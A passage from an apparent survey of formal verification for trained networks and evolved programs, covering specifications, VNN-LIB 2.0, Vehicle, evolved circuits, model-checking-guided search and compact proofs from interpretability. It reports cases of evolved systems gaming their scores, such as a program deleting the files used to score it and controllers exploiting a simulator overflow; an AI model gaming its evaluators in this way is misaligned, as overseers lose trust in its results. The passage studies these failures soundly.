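| Monotonicity | If x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′) | NN4Sys: estimates of how many database records match a query |
| Physical limits | For every x in X, lowest − t ≤ f(x) ≤ highest + t | ml4acopf: the output of generators in a power grid |
| Agreement with a reference model g | For every x in X, g(x) − u ≤ f(x) ≤ g(x) + u | LinearizeNN: control of a taxiing aircraft |

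Monotonicity comes from knowledge of the task. Widening a database query can't reduce the number of records that match it, so a model's estimate of that number shouldn't fall either.

Physical limits come from engineering. A generator has a lowest and a highest output, and the power entering each junction of the grid must equal the power leaving it. But the benchmark's proposers also had to choose how much demand may vary and how large a violation to tolerate. They adjusted both until a simple search no longer found a violation easily, and they acknowledge that their variations in demand don't exactly match physical laws. A grid operator would more likely base the tolerance on what the equipment can withstand.

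Agreement with a reference model is useful when the reference is easier to analyse than the network. In LinearizeNN, the reference is a set of linear formulas, each for its own range of aircraft positions and headings. If the network stays within u of the formulas, a proof about the formulas that allows for an error of u also applies to the network. Any mistake in the formulas can also carry over to the network. The reference can also be another network. If a small network chooses the same class as a large one for every input in X, the small one can safely replace the large one on those inputs.

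Bollig gives a formula for fairness that requires a network that grants loans to make the same decision about any two applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender. A network could satisfy the formula and still disadvantage an ethnic group by relying on postcodes, if the group is concentrated in certain areas.

None of these formulas specifies what the network is supposed to recognise. A network that gives every image the same class satisfies the first formula in the table. We can exclude that network by requiring the right class for a, but then the requirement applies only near images that are already labelled.

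### When the right answer changes inside the region

Local robustness is a substitute for the requirement that unimportant changes shouldn't affect the answer. It fails if the region around an input also contains important changes. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a handwritten 7 differs from a 1 only by a bar of brightness 0.8, and people notice the bar only if its brightness is above 0.5. With ε = 0.4, the region around the 7 includes an image whose bar has brightness 0.4. People read that image as a 1, but the specification requires the answer 7. A network that provably satisfies the specification is therefore wrong about this image.

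In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) altered images to test classifiers that had proofs of robustness. The changes were small enough for the proofs to cover, but human labellers put the altered images in a different class. The classifiers kept their original answers, as the proofs guaranteed, and so were wrong.

A smaller ε avoids this problem but leaves out many harmless changes, so no single value of ε matches what people mean by "looks the same". If a camera moves slightly, the whole photograph may shift by one pixel. At the edge of a white road marking, a pixel's value can then go from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The shifted photograph looks the same to us, but it is far outside a region in which each pixel may change by only 1/255.

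### Boxes that stand for a meaning

The substitution is less direct for language. Recent EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. The safeNLP benchmark from the 2025 competition turns part of this requirement into a property that verifiers can check. It starts with a question such as "Are you a robot?" and variations with typing errors, repeated or missing words, or different phrasing. A language model computes an embedding, a list of 30 numbers, for each sentence. A small network must give the right class to every point in a box around these embeddings.

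Each box represents a set of sentences with the same meaning. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between such regions and the meanings they are supposed to represent.

The mismatch arises partly because most points in a box aren't the embedding of any sentence. A proof that covers infinitely many points may therefore cover hardly any sentences.

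A box can also contain a sentence with the wrong meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding of this sentence is in the box, a network can pass verification only by misclassifying it.

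To measure how many sentences a proof covers, Casadio and colleagues drew boxes of different sizes around the embeddings of questions from two collections, one about robot identity and one medical. They then generated new variations of the questions and counted how many had embeddings inside the boxes.

| Boxes | Robot questions: boxes proved | Robot questions: new variations inside | Medical questions: boxes proved | Medical questions: new variations inside |
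|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each number may change by 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Each number may change by 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| One large box for the whole class | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |

For the medical network, the verifier proved the properties of nearly 98% of the smallest boxes, but these boxes contain only 10 of the 11,209 new variations. Larger boxes contain more sentences, but the verifier could prove the properties of few or none of these boxes. It used approximations, so some of the unproved properties may still be true.

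The share of sentences inside the boxes matters because a proof is useful only for sentences nobody has written yet, and a box that will never contain another sentence guarantees nothing about those. Once a sentence has arrived, we would have to compute its embedding and compare the 30 numbers with the box to find out whether the proof covers it. We could instead give the embedding to the network and see its answer.

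Boxes built from variations, as in safeNLP, did better than boxes of a fixed size on both measures. Casadio and colleagues attribute this partly to the boxes' size and partly to their shape, which follows the directions in which the variations differ. They also found that training on the worst points inside such boxes made networks easier to verify. But the share of variations inside a box is only an estimate of its usefulness, because a program generated the variations and real users may phrase their questions differently.

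### A language for queries

Once someone has chosen a property, they have to write it in a form that a verifier accepts. Most verifiers use VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, describe four weaknesses of the first version and how the second addresses them:

| Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| No formal grammar, so developers of different tools adopted incompatible variants | A formal grammar |
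| One network with a single input list and a single output list | Several networks, several inputs and outputs, and access to hidden layers |
| No way to state what kind of numbers the network uses | A numeric type for every input and output, such as 32-bit floating-point |
| No exact definition of what a query means | A formal semantics, which assigns each query a mathematical statement |

The limits of the format affected what people verified. Version 1.0 couldn't directly relate a network's output to its input, so LinearizeNN added connections that copied the input into the output. For properties involving two networks, people merged the networks into one file before verification. As a result, the file they verified was not the one they would deploy.

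In version 2.0, we can write the monotonicity of a network directly. We declare a network with input A and output B, and a second network with input C and output D, and state that the two networks are equal. Since queries describe violations, we assert that A ≤ C and B > D. The network is monotonic if no inputs satisfy both assertions. Declaring the networks equal also lets the verifier reuse bounds calculated for one copy when it analyses the other.

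A query can refer to the values of hidden units, for example by requiring a certain output whenever a particular unit is above 0.5.

The numeric types make explicit whether the verifier must account for rounding. A user who chooses the type "real" lets the verifier treat the network as a function on the real numbers, and accepts that the result may not hold for the program that runs. With a floating-point type, the verifier must reason about the numbers the computer actually uses.

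Defining the semantics of the VNN-LIB standard was difficult because ONNX, the usual file format for networks, has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any file format must provide, such as a rule that determines which function a file computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. They also wrote the standard in Agda, a program that checks proofs, to ensure that its parts are consistent with one another.

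The new version still allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The power-grid benchmark involves sines and cosines, so its network has to include them. A formal semantics also can't show that a query expresses what its author wanted.

### From metres to a solver query

Even a correct query can be hard to recognise as the original requirement. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) presents a language for writing requirements in ordinary units and a compiler that translates them for a verifier. Its example is a car on a straight road six metres wide, with a crosswind. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per unit of time. The requirement is that the car never leaves the road.

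The controller is a network that receives the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change in sideways velocity, c. Daggitt and colleagues require that whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

−1.25 < c + 2x − y < 1.25

This requirement is sufficient to keep the car on the road. In each unit of time, the car's position changes by its sideways velocity plus the wind speed. It follows that

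next position = 2·(current position) − (previous position) + c + (change in wind speed)

Replacing the two positions with the sensor readings adds an error of at most 2·0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The change in wind adds at most 1. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which is on the road. The next reading is then at most 3.25, so the same argument applies again, and a car that starts safely never leaves the road.

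The network doesn't receive metres. To make training easier, the program rescales each reading from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, so x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4. Substituting these gives 2x − y = 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. To look for a violation of the upper limit, the compiler has to ask whether there are values of x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 for which

c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25

A second query uses ≤ 2.75 for the lower limit. An engineer who knows the road and the sensor could review the version in metres, but would probably not know what 5.25 means.

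The whole proof combines three results from different tools:

- **Agda** checks that any controller that meets the requirement keeps the car on the road.
- **Vehicle** translates the requirement in metres into queries about the rescaled numbers.
- **Marabou** checks that the trained network satisfies those queries.

Daggitt and colleagues also use the term "embedding gap", but they mean the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about a network with proofs about the program around it. Vehicle fills this gap by using one specification for all the tools. It can also turn the specification into a training loss that grows as the network violates the requirement more. If someone retrains the network, Agda rejects the old result because the network's file has changed.

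Vehicle can express only what the verifier can handle, so its queries are limited to linear conditions. It also needs to be given a requirement to translate. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is not easy to apply to vision and language, which lack clearly defined criteria for correctness.

The car, which Daggitt and colleagues call a toy example, doesn't need a network either. The formula c = y − 2x makes c + 2x − y exactly 0, so it always meets the requirement. A real controller would also have to reach a destination and avoid obstacles. They suggest designing such systems so that people can verify the safety requirements while the network learns to do the other tasks well.

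### Specifications that are themselves learned

When people can't write down what a pedestrian looks like, another network may be able to supply the definition. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark that defines the permitted inputs with a generative model, a network that produces images. The model takes a handwritten digit and a short list of numbers and returns a slanted version of the digit. The specification requires a classifier to classify correctly every image the model can produce from a given range of those numbers. Slanting a digit changes many pixels by large amounts, so no small box of pixel values would include these images. A verifier can treat the generative model and the classifier as one long network and apply its usual methods.

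Another benchmark also uses a network to check the output. A generator produces an image of a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The specification requires the estimate to stay close to the requested distance, so nobody has to define what a vehicle ten metres away looks like.

For the pedestrian detector, the judge could be a vision-language model, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase. The specification might then require the detector to report a pedestrian whenever the score for "a pedestrian" is above 0.9. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this as a query about two networks with the same input, but a verifier would have to analyse both networks. Vision-language models are usually far larger than the small vision transformers on which verifiers already fail to resolve many queries.

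A specification can also come from inside the network. For example, we can record which ReLUs are on for nearly all training images of a 7, then require the answer 7 for every input that turns those ReLUs on. A pattern like this can cover a much larger region than a box around one image. In Bollig's network for the larger of two numbers, the first ReLU is on exactly when x₁ exceeds x₂, so the specification "whenever the first ReLU is on, the output is x₁" covers half of the plane. But a pattern from a trained classifier may include its mistakes. If some 1s also turn on the ReLUs recorded for 7, the specification requires the answer 7 for those 1s, and a proof shows only that the later layers are consistent with the earlier ones.

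All of these approaches face a regress. A proof about the detector depends on the specifying network, which has no specification of its own. Verifying that network would require another specification, which might have to come from a third network. The networks may also share errors. Suppose the generator draws a vehicle at 15 metres whenever it receives a request for 10, and the second network reads 15 metres as 10. The estimate always matches the request, so the proof succeeds although both networks are wrong.

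One reply is that the specifying network needs evidence rather than a formal proof. People can judge whether a sample of generated images is realistic, or compare the generator's output with measurements. The regress ends as it does for ordinary software, where someone eventually has to judge whether the specification describes the world correctly. The result is a guarantee that the detector works in the conditions on the road if the generator covers them.

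This reply is reasonable, but the guarantee is only as strong as the evidence for its condition. Suppose tests show that the generator can reproduce 95% of real foggy scenes. The proof doesn't cover the other 5%, which may be the unusual scenes in which the detector is most likely to fail. Training the judge separately, on different data, reduces the risk of shared errors but doesn't remove it. Proposals to use a model of the world as the specification for advanced AI raise the same questions on a much larger scale.

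### Can the pieces be consistent and complete?

A specification made of many local requirements may contradict itself. For example, it may require a network to keep each given image's label when every pixel changes by at most ε. If two of the given images have different labels but no pixel differs between them by more than 2ε, some images lie within ε of both. The specification requires two labels for each of those images, so no network can satisfy it. If brightness ranges from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, any two given images with different labels conflict, because the image whose pixels all have brightness 0.5 is within ε of both.

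We can check for such conflicts without a network by comparing the images in pairs. For 10,000 images there are about 50 million pairs, which a computer can compare quickly. Choosing a smaller ε removes the conflicts, but a consistent specification can still be wrong. In the earlier example, the required label is wrong for part of the region around the faint 7, whether or not it conflicts with another image.

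If we require a network to be robust around every possible image, not just the labelled ones, only a network that gives every image the same answer can pass, and such a network is useless as a classifier. In an ordinary image file, brightness changes in steps of 1/255, so we can turn any image into any other in at most 255 steps, none of which changes any pixel by more than 1/255. If no step may change the answer, the first and last images must have the same class.

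Local requirements also leave most inputs uncovered. In the experiment with robot questions, the 3,400 smallest boxes together have less than 10⁻⁴⁶ of the volume of the large box for the whole class. Volume exaggerates the problem, since most of the large box contains no sentences, but the small boxes still missed 98% of the new variations.

We can make such a specification complete by adding a default rule, such as "outside the boxes, answer 'unknown'". It is also consistent if the boxes don't conflict. But a network that followed it exactly would answer "unknown" to 98% of those variations, so it would be useless as a classifier. For a camera, nobody can define the set of inputs the specification has to cover, because that would require a formula for every image the camera might take.

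### Does a trained network have a specification at all?

Philosophers of computer science disagree about whether correctness is the right concept for trained networks. Angius and Plebe (2023) argue in *From Coding To Curing* that it is not. In deep learning, developers mainly select and improve the training data, and what the model does depends more on the data than on its algorithms. Angius and Plebe conclude that such a model doesn't implement a specification in the usual sense, and that we should instead ask whether experiments show it is valid for its purpose.

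Their account fits the pedestrian detector well. Its developers never had a definition of a pedestrian, so there is no formal specification against which to verify the network as a whole, and evidence that it works has to come from tests.

Bollig takes the contrary view that correctness is a relation between a network and a formula, and that it doesn't matter whether a person chose the weights, gradient descent found them or somebody guessed them. Hoare's conditions for programs work the same way, since the truth of P{Q}R doesn't depend on how anyone wrote Q.

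The network in Daggitt and colleagues' car also fits Angius and Plebe's account less well. People derived its requirement from the width of the road before training, could use that requirement in the loss, and checked the trained network against it. It seems right to call this controller correct with respect to the requirement, even though nobody chose its weights by hand. The two views are compatible if we always state which requirement we mean when we call a network correct. For example, we can prove that a detector is robust near a thousand photographs, but we still need experiments to test how well it recognises pedestrians.

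When nobody can specify the right output, people sometimes specify a procedure instead. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, find no formal specification of a correct verdict. The closest substitute is the procedure that professional fact-checkers follow. Four of the five commitments in the fact-checkers' code of principles concern the process, such as naming sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. Developers of a pedestrian detector could specify how to collect images, who labels them and which tests the network must pass. An auditor can check whether the developers followed these rules, but following them doesn't guarantee that the detector will recognise a given pedestrian.

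## Can evolved programs and circuits be verified?

The "evolutionary search" that Turing proposed in 1948 can design circuits as well as programs. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) evolved a circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Its output had to be 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small cells. Bits in the chip's memory determine which logical function each cell computes and which neighbours it connects to. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the 64-by-64 grid, so each candidate was a string of the 1,800 bits needed to configure that corner. A computer loaded each candidate into the chip, sent it ten half-second bursts, each of one of two tones, and measured the output. Candidates scored higher when their average output voltage differed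 more between the two tones.

Thompson allowed no clock and no off-chip components. This made the task difficult, because a signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. None of the 50 random strings he started with could do the task at all. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no mistakes visible on an oscilloscope.

He then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 of the 100 did, and some of these had no chain of connections leading to the output. The function output of one cell was not connected to anything, yet holding it constant severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells affect their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

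The circuit worked across the 10 °C range of temperatures that occurred while it was evolving. At 43 °C and at 23.5 °C, its output for one of the tones became unsteady. Thompson also worried that it would fail on another chip of the same type, because no two chips have exactly the same delays. To investigate, he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance there.

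### What a digital proof would have missed

Thompson's goal is easy to specify, but the circuit is hard to describe. A verifier for digital circuits represents each cell as a function that turns 0s and 1s into a 0 or a 1. In this description, a cell whose output goes nowhere can't affect anything, so a verifier could prove that holding it constant is harmless, even though doing so on the actual chip can disrupt the circuit.

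The cells are groups of transistors, and their voltages can lie between the values that stand for 0 and 1. Designers keep the digital description accurate by following rules, such as using a clock to make each part of a circuit wait until its inputs have settled. Thompson deliberately imposed no such rules, and some of the earlier circuits in his experiment oscillated too fast for the cells to switch fully between 0 and 1. An accurate description would need equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon, which he considered impractical for a human designer.

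A trained network doesn't have this problem, because it runs on a computer whose designers did follow the rules.

### A score is a partial specification

Unlike a specification, a fitness function ranks candidates without defining which ones are acceptable. A perfect score shows only that a candidate did well on what the function measured. Thompson's function measured the response to two tones in one corner of one chip at the temperatures of his laboratory, so the unsteady output at 43 °C didn't violate any requirement he had set.

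*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many cases in which evolved systems scored well without doing what the researchers wanted. Some involved GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolution and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. For a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no elements out of order.

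The tests did not check the permutation condition in the textbook specification for sorting. Replacing the tests with a proof would not have helped, because a verifier given the same incomplete specification would have proved the empty-list program correct.

In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched some text files. One candidate deleted the files, after which the scoring program gave that candidate and its competitors perfect scores. A proof does prevent this kind of failure, because a verifier analyses the candidate's code without running it, so the candidate cannot alter the specification.

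In the third case, the model was wrong. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier, using a simulation that penalised strong forces on the aircraft. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, but they applied forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. The requirement was sensible, but a proof that relied on the simulator's calculation would have wrongly shown that these controllers met it.

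### Model checking as the score

Another weakness of tests is that they cover only some inputs. *Automated program repair using genetic programming and model checking* therefore describes test cases as partial specifications and proposes scoring repairs with a model checker instead. Katz and Peled (2016), in *Synthesizing, correcting and improving code, using model checking-based genetic programming*, credit Colin Johnson with the first paper on this use of model checking.

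Johnson (2007), in *Genetic Programming with Fitness based on Model Checking*, evolved controllers for a coffee machine. Each controller was a finite state machine, which moves between a fixed set of states such as "coffee" and "reset". The specification listed properties describing what can or must happen over time, and each controller's score was the number of properties that the model checker confirmed.

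On the first task, which had eight properties, 25 of 30 runs produced a controller that satisfied all of them, after 6.5 generations on average. The second machine had to serve coffee for one coin and tea for two. None of the 30 runs satisfied all 17 of its properties, but seven satisfied 16.

Search is difficult with such a score because a property is either true or false, so a controller gets no credit for nearly satisfying it. Johnson therefore included easier versions of some properties. For example, one requires only that the machine *can* reset after serving coffee, while a stricter one requires that it *must*. He also made the rule against free coffee require that coffee be obtainable. Otherwise, a machine that never served anything would have satisfied the rule, much as the empty list satisfied the sorting tests.

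Tests and proofs can also complement each other. Tsarev and Egorov (2011) evolved a controller for lift doors. When they scored candidates on tests alone, the resulting controller worked improperly in some cases. Adding verification to the score produced a correct controller. Verification alone did not perform well because it allowed very few different scores.

### An evolved algorithm for taking turns

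Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, used a finer score. (This is Gal Katz, not the Guy Katz who developed Reluplex.) For each property, their model checker distinguishes four levels:

1. No run of the program satisfies the property.
2. Some runs satisfy it and others don't.
3. A run can violate it only by making infinitely many choices that avoid a path on which it would be satisfied.
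4. Every run satisfies it.

They applied this to mutual exclusion, a classic problem in which two processes share a resource, such as a printer, that only one may use at a time. A process that wants the resource must also get it eventually. Safety takes priority in the score, so a program gets no credit for giving processes access if it sometimes lets both use the resource at once.

The search rediscovered known solutions and found some new ones. One of the new ones gives each process a flag, which is 1 while the process wants or uses the resource, and adds a shared bit called *turn*:

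| Step | Process 0 | Process 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set flag 0 to 1 | Set flag 1 to 1 |
| 2 | Set *turn* to 0 | Set *turn* to 1 |
| 3 | Wait until flag 1 equals *turn* | Wait until flag 0 differs from *turn* |
| 4 | Use the resource | Use the resource |
| 5 | Set flag 0 to 0 | Set flag 1 to 0 |

If only process 0 wants the resource, flag 1 and *turn* are both 0, so process 0 enters. If both want it, both flags are 1. Process 0 may then enter only if *turn* is 1, and process 1 only if *turn* is 0, so whichever process set *turn* last has to wait. Katz and Peled suggest that this algorithm may be simpler than Peterson's algorithm, a well-known solution, because each process waits on a single condition. But the computer has to compare two shared bits in one uninterruptible step.

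The two processes share three bits, and each process's code has only a few positions, so the system has at most a few hundred states. A model checker can examine every state and every order in which the two processes might take their steps, which gives a proof even though no person designed the algorithm.

The method can't provide such a proof for an arbitrary number of processes, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program is correct for every number. Katz and Peled instead check many particular arrangements of processes and accept a program that passes them all. They evolve the arrangements too, giving high scores to those that make the current program fail. They used these checks to find an error in α-core, a published protocol for coordinating processes, and then evolved a correction. There is strong evidence that the correction works, but no general proof. They recommend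 the method only for short programs, from tens of lines to a couple of hundred, because the model checker has to run on every candidate.

### Learning from counterexamples

A failed proof attempt can provide a test for later candidates. Katz and Peled showed this on programs without loops, using the solver Z3 in place of the model checker. One task was to compute the average of two whole numbers, rounded down, without any intermediate result becoming too large for the computer's fixed number of bits.

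For each candidate program, the solver searches for an input that produces a wrong answer. If it finds one, that input is added to a set of test cases, and later candidates are scored on how many of these cases they handle correctly. Running the tests is faster than calling the solver, and it gives partial credit to programs that pass only some of them. If the solver shows that no input produces a wrong answer, the program is proved correct for every input of the size checked.

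The search went through these three programs. The numerical examples are for 8-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 255.

| Candidate | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add X and Y, then halve | Wrong for large inputs | For 200 and 100, the sum 300 overflows to 44, which gives 22 instead of 150 |
| Halve X and Y separately, then add | Wrong if both are odd | For 3 and 5, it gives 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 4 |
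| Add (X and Y) to half of (X xor Y) | Correct | For 3 and 5, it gives 1 + 3 = 4 |

"X and Y" keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers, and "X xor Y" keeps those that are 1 in exactly one. A 1 that both numbers have in the same position counts twice in their sum, so X + Y equals twice "X and Y" plus "X xor Y". Halving this gives the third program. The solver's verdict doesn't include this explanation, but the program is short enough for a reader to work it out.

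### Multipliers with a proved error bound

Some applications can tolerate small errors in arithmetic, and a circuit allowed to make them can be smaller and use less power. For example, a multiplier for two 2-bit numbers needs four output bits because 3 × 3 = 9. If it returns 7 for that one product, three bits are enough. According to *Evolutionary Algorithms in Approximate Computing* (2021), researchers first evolved such approximations at the level of individual gates in 2013.

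Češka, Matyáš and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Verifiability-Driven Strategy for Evolutionary Approximation of Arithmetic Circuits*, added a proof of the largest possible error. They measure it as the greatest difference between the correct and approximate outputs over all inputs, divided by the largest number the output bits can represent. For the 2-bit multiplier this is 2/15, or about 13%. The search works as follows:

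1. Start with a correct circuit and an error limit.
2. Make a few random changes to the gates or their connections.
3. Discard the new circuit if it is larger than the best one so far.
4. Connect the new circuit and the correct one to the same inputs, and add logic that outputs 1 if their results differ by more than the limit. Ask a solver for an input that produces this 1.
5. If the solver proves that there is none, keep the new circuit and return to step 2. If it finds one, or gives up, discard the new circuit.

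A 16-bit multiplier has more than four billion possible pairs of inputs, far too many to try for each of the hundreds of thousands of candidates in a typical search. The solver makes the proof feasible, but while it needed less than a second for some 16-bit multipliers, it took several minutes for others of similar structure. Changed copies of a slow circuit tend to be slow as well, so accepting one can stall the search.

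Češka and colleagues therefore limit how much the solver may backtrack. This steers the search towards circuits that are easy to verify. With an error limit of 0.01% and one hour of search, a high fixed limit on backtracking reduced the 16-bit multiplier only to 96.7% of its original size. Starting with a low limit and raising it when progress stopped reduced it to 57.9%. These are the median sizes after six hours with the second method:

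| Circuit | Original number of gates | Size left with 0.1% error | Size left with 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit multiplier | 1,525 | 33.5% | 15.9% |
| 32-bit multiplier with addition | 1,788 | 35.1% | 15.3% |
| 23-bit divider | 1,512 | 62.8% | 31.0% |

Size here is the total area of the gates, which usually gives a good estimate of power consumption too.

The savings are large, but so is the permitted error relative to small products. A 16-bit multiplier's output can represent numbers up to about 4.3 billion, so an error bound of 0.1% of that range allows any product to be wrong by up to 4.3 million. A circuit that returned four million for 2 × 3 could meet the specification. The proof doesn't establish whether the bound is useful, since that depends on the application.

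Qi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitsDNA*, evolved 8-bit multipliers that can switch between four levels of accuracy, each with a proved limit on its error. When the solver runs out of time on a candidate, a separate process tests it on all 65,536 pairs of inputs while the search continues. With short time limits, fewer than 1% of solver calls timed out, but those candidates made up more than 80% of the circuits that passed.

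While running an image classifier, one of these circuits reduced area multiplied by power by 56% compared with an exact multiplier. This was in its least accurate mode, which allows errors of up to 12% of the largest product. Qi and colleagues also found that with multiplication errors of up to 5.5%, and after some further training, one network's accuracy fell from 92.98% to 91.5%. The error limit for each multiplication is proved, but the effect on accuracy was measured by testing. A robustness proof for the original network wouldn't apply to this hardware unless it allowed for the multiplication errors.

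### When a language model proposes the changes

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models instead of random mutation to propose changes to programs, and automatic evaluators score the results. The proposed changes can be larger and more sensible than random ones, but how much we can conclude about the final program still depends on the evaluator.

Suppose such a system proposes a way to multiply the complex numbers a + bi and c + di with three multiplications instead of the usual four. It computes k₁ = c(a + b), k₂ = a(d − c) and k₃ = b(c + d), then returns k₁ − k₃ as the real part and k₁ + k₂ as the imaginary part. Expanding the brackets gives ac − bd and ad + bc, which proves that the formula is correct for all numbers, regardless of what proposed it. A claim that the new program runs 20% faster would rest instead on measurements from particular computers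 and inputs.

### What still resists proof

An evolved program in a formal language can be given to an ordinary verifier, just as a trained network can. Bollig's argument that the origin of a network's weights is irrelevant to its correctness also applies to evolved code. So evolved systems do not all resist formal methods. Thompson's circuit does, because nobody has an exact description of it that a verifier could use. If Thompson had required a clock and other standard rules, the digital description would have been accurate, though the circuit would probably have needed more cells.

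Programs with loops are an intermediate case. The proof of Hoare's division program depends on the equation x = r + y·q, and a person who writes such a loop usually has some idea of why it works. Nobody has that idea in advance for an evolved loop, so someone has to find an equation like this afterwards. Katz and Peled avoided the problem by using programs without loops, or systems with few enough states to check every state.

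An advantage of evolution is that it can discard every candidate that is hard to verify, as Češka and colleagues do. This also discards some good designs.

Using a verifier to select candidates also makes the verifier's bugs more dangerous. A programmer who submits one program is unlikely to trigger an obscure bug by accident, but an evolutionary search submits hundreds of thousands and keeps those the verifier accepts, so it could exploit such a bug just as Feldt's controllers exploited the overflow. This is a strong reason to require checkable certificates.

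## Does understanding a network's internals help to prove things about it?

A verifier can prove a property of a trained network without using any account of what the units do or explaining why the property holds, as the solver did when it checked the evolved averaging program. The extreme case is a brute-force proof, which establishes the network's exact behaviour by running it on every permitted input but does not explain that behaviour.

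A proof can also start from an explanation of how the network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study which internal computations produce a network's behaviour. If they can show that a network hardly uses the order of its inputs, for example, a prover may not have to examine every order separately. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) compares 102 ways of proving the same sort of statement to test how much this kind of knowledge helps.

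### A network that finds the largest number

The experiments used 151 small transformers, each trained to return the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has about 8,300 parameters and one attention head, a component that gives every item in the list a positive weight and adds up the items' contributions in proportion to those weights. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all lists.

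The researchers studied one network's weights in detail and then confirmed their findings on the others. The mechanism has two steps:

1. The head gives more attention to larger numbers. An increase of 1 multiplies a number's attention by about 3.4.
2. Each number raises the output score for itself, in proportion to the attention it receives.

For the list 12, 41, 7, 40, the 41 gets about 77% of the attention and the 40 gets nearly all the rest, so 41 has the highest score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of lists. Neither the positions of the numbers nor a direct connection from the last number to the output has much effect.

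### Three proofs of the same kind

Each proof gives a lower limit on the share of the 16.8 million possible lists that the network gets right. The brute-force proof runs the network on every possible list.

The second proof needs only lists with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. To see why, take the list 50, 7, 23, 31 and ignore the small effects of position. Suppose we want to rule out the wrong answer 23. Each item contributes something to the score of 23 minus the score of 50, and the network avoids this mistake if the total is negative. Say the 50 contributes −20, the 31 contributes −1, the 7 contributes 2 and the 23 contributes 5, for a total of −14. The list 50, 7, 7, 31 has a total of −17, and 50, 23, 23, 31 has a total of −11. The original total is the average of these two, so if both simpler lists have negative totals, the original must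 too. (Dividing by the total attention changes the size of these numbers but not their sign.)

The third group of proofs considers only two numbers at a time and assumes the worst about the rest. Taking worst cases separately can make the proved bound weaker than necessary. Suppose one part of the calculation gives 10 if the largest number is 50 and 0 if it is 60, while another part gives 0 and 10 respectively. The sum is always 10, but the separate minimums add up to 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimums. On the simplest of these proofs, the change raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

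| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Two numbers at a time | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| The same, with simplified tables for attention and the direct connection | 2^21 | 61.0% | 2^13 |

The last column counts the free values still needed to describe the network's behaviour, given the structure that the proof assumes. The brute-force proof assumes no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each list. The second proof mainly needs three 64-by-64 tables.

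These proofs are valid even if the account of the mechanism is mistaken. Wherever the account leaves something out, the proof assumes the values that would lower the network's accuracy most, so a poor account leads to a weak bound on accuracy.

The reduction in computation matters more for longer lists. The brute-force proof was feasible only for lists of up to four numbers. For ten numbers, it would have to check about 10¹⁸ lists. The second proof would need only about six times as much computation for ten numbers as for four, because the amount grows with the square of the length.

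### What resisted compression

The attention table records how much attention the last number gives to each of the others. Its rows are almost identical because the number giving attention hardly affects how that attention is distributed, so one row describes most of the table. Among the proofs that use this simplification, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose tables fitted it better, even though the proofs were not longer.

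Gross and colleagues found no such shortcut for the copying table and had to multiply out its matrices in full. Copying 64 numbers perfectly would require 64 dimensions, but the network passes them through only 32. The researchers know that this part of the network copies numbers, but they suggest that they could not shorten the proof partly because they don't understand how it copies so many in so few dimensions.

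Small errors caused another problem. The attention table is the product of several matrices, and each can be simplified with little error. But the researchers did not know how the errors combine, so they had to assume the worst case. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. For example, 100 errors that are each +1 or −1 could add up to 100, but if their signs are random and independent, the sum is typically about 10 in size.

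### Adding on a clock

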